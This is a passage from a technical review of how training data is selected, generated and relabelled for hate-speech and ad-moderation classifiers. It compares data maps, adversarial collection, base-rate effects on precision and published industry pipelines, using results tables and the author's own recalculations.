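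The danger is greatest if a team generates text for only one label. If all the machine-written comments in the training data are harmless, a classifier may learn that machine-like writing is harmless, and then miss abuse that someone wrote with a language model. The team should generate similar numbers of comments for both labels and test on human-written comments. It can also train a small classifier to distinguish generated from human comments within each label. If the small classifier does this easily, the main classifier could learn the same distinction.

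Generated text can also repeat a few ideas in many wordings. ToxiGen has about 10,000 harmless statements for each demographic group, based on 20 to 50 original sentences, or about 200 to 500 statements for each original. A team can cluster similar texts and compare each cluster's share of the generated data with its share of real posts, using the divergence measure that Pandia and colleagues applied to training subsets. It should also put all the texts generated from one original sentence in either the training set or the test set, since a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising close copies. The team can add generated texts in batches and stop when accuracy on independent human-written posts no longer rises.

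## Tests on posts taken from social platforms

Both methods have helped less on posts from Twitter and Reddit than on test sets designed to be difficult. Training on the hard-to-learn third of a Twitter dataset reduced some kinds of false positive but hardly changed the gap between Black and white authors. DynaHate's adversarial rounds raised scores on HateCheck by more than 30 points but did not raise them on Reddit posts from Singapore. Precision on a random sample of tweets is lower still, partly because few of them are hateful.

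### Selecting tweets with a data map

Zhou and colleagues used a data map to divide their 86,000 labelled tweets into regions, then trained RoBERTa-large on a third of the tweets at a time, keeping the proportion of toxic tweets the same in every subset. The table gives means over three runs, in percent. The last three columns give false positive rates on harmless tweets that contain an inoffensive identity word, that contain a swear word, or that a program classified as African American English.

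| Training data | Accuracy | Identity words | Swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2 | 10.2 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 9.3 | 67.2 | 16.7 |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3 | 7.4 | 64.4 | 16.0 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 94.5 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 13.7 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 94.0 | 5.9 | 60.3 | 19.5 |

Training on the hard-to-learn third gave the best accuracy, 94.50% compared with 94.21% for all the data, or about 37 more correct answers on 12,893 test tweets. Discarding the other two-thirds of this dataset therefore did not reduce overall accuracy.

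The improvement on identity words came with more missed toxic tweets. All the published rates in that column fit a count of 293 harmless tweets, so the false positives fell from 30 to about 18. Another 309 tweets with identity words were toxic. The F1 score on all 602 tweets was almost the same after training on all the data (89.8) as after training on the hard-to-learn third (89.5), which is possible only if the second classifier missed more of the toxic tweets. The scores imply about 33 misses for the first classifier and 44 for the second. The second classifier therefore flagged fewer of these tweets but made about as many errors in total.

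Training on easy examples reduced these false positives just as much, to 5.9%, although identity words correlated more strongly with the toxic label in that subset (0.077) than in the full dataset (0.045). The correlation among hard-to-learn tweets was 0.008. The false positive rate can therefore fall even when a shortcut in the training data gets no weaker. Training on the easy subset also produced the most misses, about 59.

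Zhou and colleagues also report false positives for terms that may or may not be offensive, such as slurs that their targets have reclaimed. Most classifiers have exactly the same rate, 85.71%, which is 12 out of 14 harmless tweets. The F1 scores rule out a much larger total. One changed decision would move the rate by seven percentage points, so these rates give almost no information about how selection affects reclaimed slurs.

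In tests on hand-written sentences, none of the data-map subsets improved the detection of abuse without swear words. Detection did improve with another method, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that receives only the suspicious words, so that the classifier gains less from relying on them. But accuracy on ordinary test tweets fell to about 90%, and the classifier still missed much of the subtle abuse.

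The same selection failed on a second Twitter dataset because Zhou and colleagues could not keep the label proportions equal. The dataset's makers had found tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech. About 83% of the tweets were toxic, including 99.7% of the easiest half. In a dataset of mostly harmless comments, the easy region would probably be almost entirely harmless. A moderation team that selects by region without keeping the label proportions equal may therefore measure the effect of a different class balance.

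### Correcting labels instead

Zhou and colleagues also tried changing labels that seemed wrong. They took the 8,260 training tweets in African American English that annotators had labelled toxic, and had GPT-3 rewrite each one in the English more typical of white Americans. In one case, "if you fuck with this" became "if you like this". If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. They changed 954 labels this way, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them, so roughly 150 of the new labels may be wrong.

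The table shows how often each classifier flagged the unlabelled tweets whose authors had stated their race.

| Training data | White authors | African American authors | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 | 1.74 |
| Random third | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 | 1.60 |
| Selected by AFLite | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 | 1.59 |
| Ambiguous third | 6.8% | 12.2% | 5.4 | 1.80 |
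| Hard-to-learn third | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 | 1.84 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 | 1.94 |
| All tweets, relabelled | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 | 1.53 |

Training on the hard-to-learn third reduced flagging for both groups by almost the same amount, so the gap between their flagging rates fell only from 5.37 to 5.31 points and the ratio between the rates got worse. Training on a random third gave a smaller gap. Relabelling cut the gap to 3.67 points, and most of the change was in tweets by African American authors. Relabelling also gave the lowest false positive rate on African American English in the labelled test set, 12.7%.

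The evidence for relabelling comes from a small number of tweets. African Americans made up 9% of the people whose tweets the researchers sampled from. If they also wrote 9% of the 12,000 sampled tweets, the drop from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 22 tweets. The relabelled classifier's overall F1 was 0.7 points lower, but the test labels probably contain the same errors as the original training labels, so they may count some of its better decisions as errors. Zhou and colleagues present the procedure as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, since GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of African American English. They recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect.

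A data map does not reveal such errors if annotators make them consistently, because the mislabelled tweets look easy to learn. Selecting hard-to-learn tweets leaves out many of the mislabelled ones but does not supply correctly labelled ones.

### Training on Reddit and testing on DynaHate

Du and colleagues also tried their data-map methods on hate speech. They trained DeBERTaV3-large on CAD, a set of Reddit posts labelled for abuse, and tested it on rounds 2 to 4 of DynaHate. They trained on about 17,000 posts, judging by the number of training steps they report. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the three rounds, for training on the ambiguous third of the posts as selected with different reference models.

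| Training examples | CAD | DynaHate, original entries | DynaHate, edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 81.0 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Random third | 76.0 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Map from DeBERTaV3-large | 80.5 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| Map from DeBERTaV3-small | 81.3 | 76.1 | 72.9 |
| Map from BERT-large | 80.5 | 78.8 | 73.0 |
| Map from ELECTRA-base | 80.4 | 77.6 | 73.4 |
| Map from ELECTRA-small | 76.7 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
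| Map from TinyBERT | 78.0 | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| FTFT with ELECTRA-base | 79.4 | 78.5 | 74.4 |

When a capable model was used to build the data map, training on the most ambiguous third of the posts worked about as well as training on all of them, and far better than training on a random third. The choice of examples mattered more on CAD than on SNLI or MultiNLI, probably because CAD is much smaller and has fewer interchangeable examples. The ambiguous third contained only about 5,800 posts, but it did not cause the training failure seen on BoolQ.

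The gains over training on all the posts are modest. FTFT, the version that stops training early, changed the score on individual parts of DynaHate by between −0.6 and +4.1 points, depending on the reference model. Scores on a single part often varied by one to three points between runs. FTFT did best with ELECTRA-base as the reference model, but this took slightly more computation than ordinary training (108 units compared with 100). With DeBERTaV3-small, it took 78 units and gained about one point on average.

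DynaHate is an adversarial dataset, so better results on it do not necessarily mean better results on what people post. Du and colleagues also used DynaHate's validation entries to choose the length of training, so the test was not fully independent of training. The only unaltered platform posts in their evaluation came from CAD. On those posts, selecting training data with a capable reference model made little difference, and the FTFT version that did best on DynaHate lost 1.6 points.

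Poor maps were easier to notice on CAD than on MultiNLI. Selecting examples with ELECTRA-small lowered the main model's F1 on CAD by more than four points, which an ordinary validation test would have revealed. The share of examples left as easy would have been a much weaker warning, because it was similar for ELECTRA-small (61.9%) and DeBERTaV3-small (62.8%), a successful reference model.

### DynaHate's classifiers on independent posts

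Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on several datasets, including the four target models from DynaHate. The first was trained on no adversarial entries and the fourth on three rounds of them, so comparing the two shows the effect of the added data. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Test set | First target model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
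| HateCheck | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DynaHate | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| HateXplain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Reddit posts from Singapore | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The first two test sets consist of sentences that people wrote to test or fool classifiers, and gains were large on both. The other three contain posts that people wrote for other reasons. Scores rose by about one point on HateXplain and three on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and fell by half a point on the Reddit posts, which is too small a difference to call a decline. The fourth model's average F1 on the Reddit posts was 0.40 for hateful posts and 0.79 for harmless ones, compared with 0.39 and 0.81 for the first model.

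Differences in definition may hide some improvement. The Singapore dataset covers "online attacks", which may include abuse that DynaHate's annotators would have called harmless because it did not target a protected group. A classifier that learned DynaHate's rules better would then score lower on the Singapore dataset. This objection applies less to HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus, but the gains there were small too.

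Across all 20 models, those that ranked high on HateCheck did not tend to rank high on the Reddit posts. The correlation was −0.27, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.13. The true correlation may be zero or slightly positive, but the result does not support choosing a classifier by its HateCheck score.

### Change over time

Di Bonaventura and colleagues chose the Reddit posts to study how well classifiers perform as language changes. New insults appear, old words take on hostile meanings, and groups reclaim slurs. They calculated F1 separately for each year from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell over the period on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. GPT-4o's score on hateful posts, for example, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

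Much of this fall probably comes from a change in the test data. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never classified a post as hateful, so its score for harmless posts depends only on the share of hateful ones, *h*:

F1 for harmless posts = 2(1 − h) / (2 − h)

Its score was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which implies that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 30% in 2022. These estimates are rough because the researchers left out answers that did not follow the instructions. When hateful posts become rarer, precision and F1 for the hateful class fall even if the classifier makes errors at the same rates.

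The published scores for 2017 are consistent with a sample of 120 posts in which GPT-4o flagged 48 of 60 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 18 of 60 harmless ones. Its scores for 2022 imply that it again flagged about 80% of the hateful posts, but wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones, up from 30%. F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60, mostly because a smaller share of the 2022 posts were hateful. With both rates unchanged, that smaller share would have reduced F1 to 0.64.

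The same calculation for DynaHate's fourth target model suggests a real decline. It caught about 37% of hateful posts in 2017 and 29% in 2022, while its false positive rate rose from 8% to 13%. But the 2017 recall figure has a standard error of about six points. Annotators wrote the adversarial entries in 2020 and 2021, closer in time to the 2022 posts than to the 2017 ones, so ageing of the training data would not explain the decline. A clearer test would be to train a classifier on posts up to a certain date and track its recall and false positive rate over the following months.

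A second experiment tested the effect of new words alone. The researchers replaced one word in each of about 340 sentences with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling", keeping the meaning the same. The first target model classified the original and edited sentences differently in 12 pairs, and the fourth did so in 22. Three rounds of adversarial data did not make the classifier more consistent on new vocabulary, and may have made it slightly less consistent. This is unsurprising, since the annotators were exploiting the weaknesses the model had at the time and could not use words that didn't exist yet.

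### When few posts are hateful

All these test sets contain a far higher share of hateful posts than a platform does. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference using a sample of all the tweets posted on September 21, 2022. The sample had 20,000 original tweets in each of eight languages and from each of four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. Three trained annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with 0.4% in English, 1.0% in German and 1.7% in the sample from India. These figures are probably slightly low, because Twitter may have removed some hateful tweets in the roughly ten minutes between posting and collection.

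The share of hateful posts, or base rate, has a large effect on precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) / [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

On HateCheck, DynaHate's fourth target model caught 95% of hateful cases and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 posts. The first row uses the share of hateful entries in the full DynaHate dataset.

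| Share of hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5,130 | 322 | 94% |
| 10% | 950 | 630 | 60% |
| 1% | 95 | 693 | 12% |
| 0.4% | 38 | 697 | 5% |

In the first case, 94% of the posts flagged by the same classifier would be hateful, compared with 12% in the third. To reach a precision of 50% when 1% of posts are hateful, the classifier would need a false positive rate of just under 1% at the same recall.

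The calculation assumes that the error rates on the platform match those on HateCheck, but they may be higher or lower. HateCheck's harmless cases were designed to resemble hate, while most real posts have nothing to do with it and should be easier to classify correctly. Real hateful posts can be vaguer than HateCheck's short sentences, so recall may be lower. A platform can also change both error rates by moving the classifier's threshold. Measuring the actual outcome requires a random sample of real posts.

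### Results on a random day of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers on their random tweets, on HateCheck and on a large sample of existing research datasets. They measured average precision. A random ordering would score about 69% on HateCheck and 0.4% on the random English tweets. The table shows results for Perspective and the five open classifiers for English, with 95% confidence intervals in the last column.

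| Classifier | HateCheck | Research datasets | Random English tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate's fourth target model | 98.7 | 55.3 | 4.2 (± 2.2) |
| Perspective | 95.1 | 52.9 | 10.1 (± 3.5) |
| BERTweet | 82.2 | 38.2 | 9.0 (± 3.9) |
| DeHateBERT | 75.0 | 48.7 | 7.2 (± 4.4) |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 74.3 | 47.2 | 2.5 (± 1.0) |
| IMSyPP | 65.9 | 21.7 | 0.6 (± 0.2) |

(A second table in the paper gives Perspective 58.9 on the research datasets.) The DynaHate model came first on HateCheck but fourth on the random tweets. Only about 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful, so its rank relative to BERTweet and DeHateBERT is uncertain. Perspective's lead over it is clearer, because their intervals do not overlap. The DynaHate model's good result on the research datasets is hard to interpret, because they probably include data it was trained on.

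The low base rate cannot explain all of the drop from 98.7 to 4.2. Suppose the model's scores for hateful and harmless posts followed two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gave the error rates seen on HateCheck. A stricter threshold that caught half of the hateful tweets would then flag only about 0.1% of the others. Even with a base rate of 0.4%, precision at that threshold would be near 70%, and average precision would be many times higher than 4.2%. The real curves may have a different shape, but the difference is so large that the model must separate hateful tweets from others much less well than it separates the cases in HateCheck.

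The definition of hate is again part of the problem. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups as hateful, for example "Greens are vermin", and these are among the most common kinds of hate in their English tweets. HateCheck's definition excludes attacks on unprotected groups, so a classifier that followed it perfectly would miss many of the tweets these annotators labelled hateful. A platform that bans only attacks on protected groups might get better results from the DynaHate model than these figures suggest.

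The German results are more favourable to adversarial collection. The classifier released with GAHD, the German adversarial dataset, scored 19.3 (± 5.0) on random tweets, about the same as Perspective's 18.8 (± 4.4). The next-best open German classifier scored 8.5 (± 2.6). The variety of GAHD's sources may have helped. But the German classifiers differ in many other ways, and Tonneau and colleagues did not test any model with and without its adversarial data. Their results therefore do not show whether ordinary examples would have produced a better or worse classifier.

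The researchers also tested two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters. The models scored 4.6 and 3.5 on the random English tweets. The researchers asked each model for a yes-or-no answer three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score, so only four scores were possible. With so few scores, it is harder for a model to rank a few hateful tweets above thousands of others. Larger and newer models may do much better, but these results don't show by how much.

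### Which tweets caused the errors

Tweets that were offensive but not hateful caused many of the false positives. They were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful tweets, depending on the language or country, and on average made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. In English, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Other high-scoring tweets quoted someone else's hateful words, or were replies that might have been hateful but could not be judged without the conversation.

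DynaHate includes harmless entries that contain swearing or quote hate, but perhaps too little variety of either. A moderation team could look for more in its own data by having people label the posts that the classifier scores as most likely to be hateful, as was done with newspaper text for GAHD. On a social platform, this search would also find real hate, and all the examples would be posts that the classifier has to handle.

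Among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed, attacks on political groups were overrepresented in 10 of the 12 samples and attacks based on gender in 7. Tonneau and colleagues then compared the targets of hate in existing datasets with those in their random tweets. Detection was better where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 languages and countries. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance.

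Coverage of the right targets may therefore matter more than size, much as variety seemed to in GAHD. But the correlation is weak evidence of causation, because it comes from only 12 cases and average precision also rises with the base rate. India, for example, had both the most hate and the highest score, 42.9.

### The amount of human review

A site can have people check everything the classifier flags. The share of all posts that they would have to read is:

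share reviewed = recall × base rate / precision

Tonneau and colleagues used this to estimate reviewers' workload with the best public classifier for each language or country. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which in English would have been about 5.1 million on that day. If they read only 1% of tweets, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hateful ones in most samples. At the English base rate, reviewers who found 80% of hateful tweets by reading 10% of all tweets would read about 31 tweets for every hateful one, a precision of 3.2%.

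Platforms can reduce this work with information the researchers did not have, such as user reports, an account's history and the rest of the conversation. They could also review widely viewed posts first, since they may care more about how many people see a hateful post than about how many hateful posts exist.

The low base rate also means that testing requires a lot of labelling. At 0.4%, a team would have to label about 50,000 random posts to find 200 hateful ones. It can reduce this work by labelling a larger share of the posts that the classifier scores highly and a smaller share of the rest, then weighting each label by the number of posts it represents. The low-scoring sample still has to be large, because only that sample can reveal hate that the classifier misses completely.

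## Reports from moderation systems in use

OpenAI, Google and Meta have published accounts of how they find hard examples for their moderation classifiers. None of them describes a data map or Dynabench-style adversarial rounds, though other operators may use either method without publishing it. The companies mostly select real posts or ads that are hard for the current model to classify, or generate new ones with a language model. Only one account, from Google's search advertising, reports an experiment on live traffic.

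### OpenAI's 2022 pipeline

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that OpenAI built to score text for eight categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

Random sampling would find few such texts, so the researchers used active learning, in which the current model's scores help decide what people label next. They scored a large random sample of production text and selected from it in three ways:

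- at random, so that some of the data still resembled ordinary traffic
- from texts that scored above a threshold, which were likely violations
- from texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain

The third way is boundary sampling, which can select different texts than a data map does. Suppose a model gives one comment probabilities of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 of being hateful over three epochs. Its variability is only 0.02, so a data map would not place it among the ambiguous examples, but boundary sampling would select it. A comment with probabilities of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.93 has a variability of 0.34, so a data map would call it ambiguous, but boundary sampling would skip it because its final score is far from the boundary. Boundary sampling needs only the current score, so it works on unlabelled posts.

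Markov and colleagues tested active learning on a classifier first trained on 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 production samples chosen from 500,000. They ran the procedure once with active learning and once with random selection. About 40% of the actively selected samples broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hate, the shares were 3.09% and 0.17%, so 6,000 new labels would include about 185 hateful texts with active learning and 10 with random selection. The classifier trained with active learning did better in every category when tested on about 5,500 production samples.

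This comparison does not show how much boundary sampling contributed. The classifier may have improved mainly because it had more violating examples to learn from, and selecting high-scoring texts alone would supply those. Neither boundary sampling nor selecting high-scoring texts finds a hateful post that the model scores at 0.02. Only the random selection can find one, but 2,000 random texts would contain about three hateful posts. Annotators who write text to fool the model can look for such errors directly.

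### Synthetic examples, red-teaming and label checks

OpenAI also used GPT-3 to write examples for categories with little data. One prompt was for a forum post about self-harm with a teenage narrator and the word "camera". People then labelled the generated examples. To reduce false positives on identity words, the researchers filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. These sentences work much like contrast pairs, because the insult is hateful only when it is about people.

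The table shows how performance on production text changed as the researchers added data. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
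| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Labelled production text improved results more than synthetic examples did in all six categories, although there was slightly less of it. The test data came from the same source as the production text, which favours that text, but the classifier also has to handle text from this source in use, so the comparison is relevant to an operator. The figures for rare categories may be imprecise, because 5,500 random samples of traffic would contain only about 14 cases of graphic violence, though the researchers may have added more.

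Checking labels also mattered for synthetic text. When Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as were in their training set and assumed each had the intended label, the classifier got worse.

OpenAI's staff also red-teamed the classifier before each release, trying to find its weaknesses. They found that it gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also gave high scores to harmless sentences like "I hate black cats!" The researchers responded by adding synthetic examples and changing the mix of training data. This resembles one round of adversarial data collection, but they do not report how often the classifier erred on the red-teamers' inputs or give a separate score for the effect of these changes. They planned an interface modelled partly on Dynabench to make red-teaming more efficient,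 but had not built it when they wrote the paper.

Some of the training data came from the HateCheck test suite, so HateCheck was no longer an independent test of this classifier. The phrase "all immigrants." appeared in 21 of these training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier learned to treat the phrase alone as hate.

To find wrong labels, the researchers split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged examples where the model's prediction differed from the recorded label, and people checked a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabelled everything flagged. Unlike a data map, this procedure scores each example with a model that has not trained on it.

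OpenAI has since replaced the 2022 classifier. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced omni-moderation-latest, which is based on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. OpenAI says the new model is more accurate, especially in languages other than English. In its information for developers, the company says it built the training data in a similar way, using real-world text stripped of identifying details, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples.

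### Google's most confusable ads

A Google Ads team uses pairs of similar ads to find the boundary. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe the procedure with clickbait as the example:

1. A language model that has not been fine-tuned for the task reads a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads.
2. A program groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those labelled clickbait and those labelled benign, and looks for clusters that overlap.
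3. Within each overlap, it finds the closest pairs of ads with different labels. If there are too many for the experts to review, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
4. Experts label these ads. A random part of their labels goes into fine-tuning the model, and the rest into testing it.
5. The fine-tuned model labels the ads again, and the process repeats until its agreement with the experts stops improving.

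Like adversarial data collection, the method retrains the model in rounds, but nobody writes new ads to fool the model. Unlike a data map, it compares the labels of neighbouring ads rather than following ads through training. It could miss a whole cluster of clickbait that the model labels benign if no similar ad has the other label.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

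They tested two small versions of Google's Gemini model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on an easier task and a harder one. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels for each task.

| Model and task | Crowdsourced labels | Curated expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
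| 3.25 billion, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The curated sets had only 250 to 450 training examples, yet the smaller model did as well with them as with the crowdsourced data, and the larger one did much better. About 40% of the curated ads were violations. If the model flagged the same share, a rise in kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 would mean its agreement with the experts rose from 69% to 79%, while the experts agreed with each other on 91% of ads.

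These figures amount to a 200- to 400-fold reduction in training data. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang publish no results.

The experiment also changed three things at once. The curated ads had expert labels, were near the boundary, and included 40% violations, compared with about 5% for the crowdsourced ads. The crowdsourced labels were much less reliable, with a kappa of 0.59 against the experts on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. A few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen ads, or on ads that the model had flagged, might have produced part of the gain. Krause and Chang say that curation reliably beats crowdsourced data only when expert agreement is above about 0.8.

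The test also favoured the curated models, because its ads came from the same selection process as their training ads. The results therefore show how well the models separate confusable ads, not how they perform on ordinary traffic, where fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait. The test sets were also small. The harder task had about 150 test ads, so a kappa of 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.08.

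### A live experiment with search ads

An ad can be acceptable by itself but offensive in response to a particular search. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Such pairs are rare, so the Google researchers started with ads that people had labelled offensive and linked them to others with similar images or landing pages. A program spread the label along these links, and the researchers used the resulting ads to find borderline pairs of searches and ads. They drew these pairs from ads that users had seen and ads that existing filters had rejected.

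People labelled several thousand of the pairs to train a large Gemini model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast classifier. In a live experiment, this classifier cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the old one, at the same false positive rate.

This is stronger evidence of practical benefit than an offline test, but it doesn't show how much the search for borderline pairs contributed. The old classifier was a simple model trained only on human labels. The new one had a different design and learned from a much larger model, and Kumar and colleagues do not report results for a version without the borderline pairs. To judge which pairs were offensive, they used a different Gemini model from the one that labelled the training data. In a test on borderline cases, when this model and an individual expert disagreed, a panel of experts sided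 with the model more often. It may still make some of the same mistakes as the labelling model, although the researchers gave it a different structure to reduce that risk.

### Generated hard positives and hard negatives

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes work at Meta on deciding whether an ad's landing page delivers what the ad promises. One model summarises the ad and the page in text, and a second classifies the summaries. A third model generates new cases by writing summaries of possible landing pages for each real ad. It writes hard positives, which are misleading but look legitimate, and hard negatives, which are legitimate but look misleading. It is told to use only scenarios that are plausible for that ad.

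The model that generates the summaries also labels them. Unlike adversarial data collection, the procedure does not select summaries that fool the current classifier. The summaries are called "hard" because the model was instructed to write hard ones, and their difficulty was not measured.

The researchers trained on about 120,000 ads, most with labels from a larger model, and tested on about 2,000 with labels that experts had corrected. They report only this offline test. The table gives F1 in percent.

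| Training data for the classifier | Legitimate ads | Misleading ads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.94 | 92.22 |
| Real ads | 74.21 | 92.52 |
| Real ads and generated cases | 74.75 | 92.66 |
| Real legitimate ads, generated misleading cases | 74.28 | 92.28 |
| Real ads and generated cases, three rounds | 79.25 | 93.73 |
| Real legitimate ads, generated misleading cases, three rounds | 78.21 | 93.58 |

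Adding generated cases to real ones raised F1 by only 0.54 points for legitimate ads and 0.14 for misleading ads, which could easily be due to chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute a larger gain of 5.04 points after three rounds to augmentation, but during those rounds they also retrained the summarising model to help the classifier. They did not run three rounds without generated cases, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

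More usefully, generated misleading ads could replace real ones. With no real misleading ads in its training data, the classifier did about as well after one round as it did with real ads alone. That could help an operator enforce a new rule before collecting examples of violations. But the underlying model already scored 92.22% on misleading ads without any training, so a rule it applies less accurately at the start would be a harder test.

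*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the closest match to adversarial rounds, a system for images. One model proposes difficult cases and another turns them into images. The system keeps an image if three AI raters disagree with each other, or if they all disagree with the target model. It records which ideas worked and uses them to propose more. When the target model classifies a new image, the researchers insert the four most similar images from this collection into its prompt, rather than retraining the model on them.

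On more than 3,000 real ads, giving the target model the written policy reduced the share of violations it missed by 56.6 percentage points. Adding the selected images brought the reduction to 59.4 points but lowered precision by about one point. Human experts disagreed about 24 of 100 selected images and 17 of 100 other images. This suggests the selected images were harder, but the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

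### Checking operators' results from outside

Outsiders cannot repeat the main comparisons because the production data is private. OpenAI released a labelled test set, but it contains public web text and generated text, not the production samples used to compare active learning with random selection. Meta's ad dataset is internal, and Google withholds the policy and absolute scores from the advertising test of its image system. The live experiment on search ads gives only a relative result, so a reduction of 80% could mean a fall from 100 offensive pairs per million to 20, or from 5 to 1.

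Companies also have more reason to publish methods that worked than those that failed, so the absence of data maps from these accounts does not show whether anyone tried them. An operator could provide better evidence without releasing private posts. It could have the same annotators label equal numbers of random, high-scoring and boundary cases, train the same model on each set, and report results on a separate random sample of traffic.
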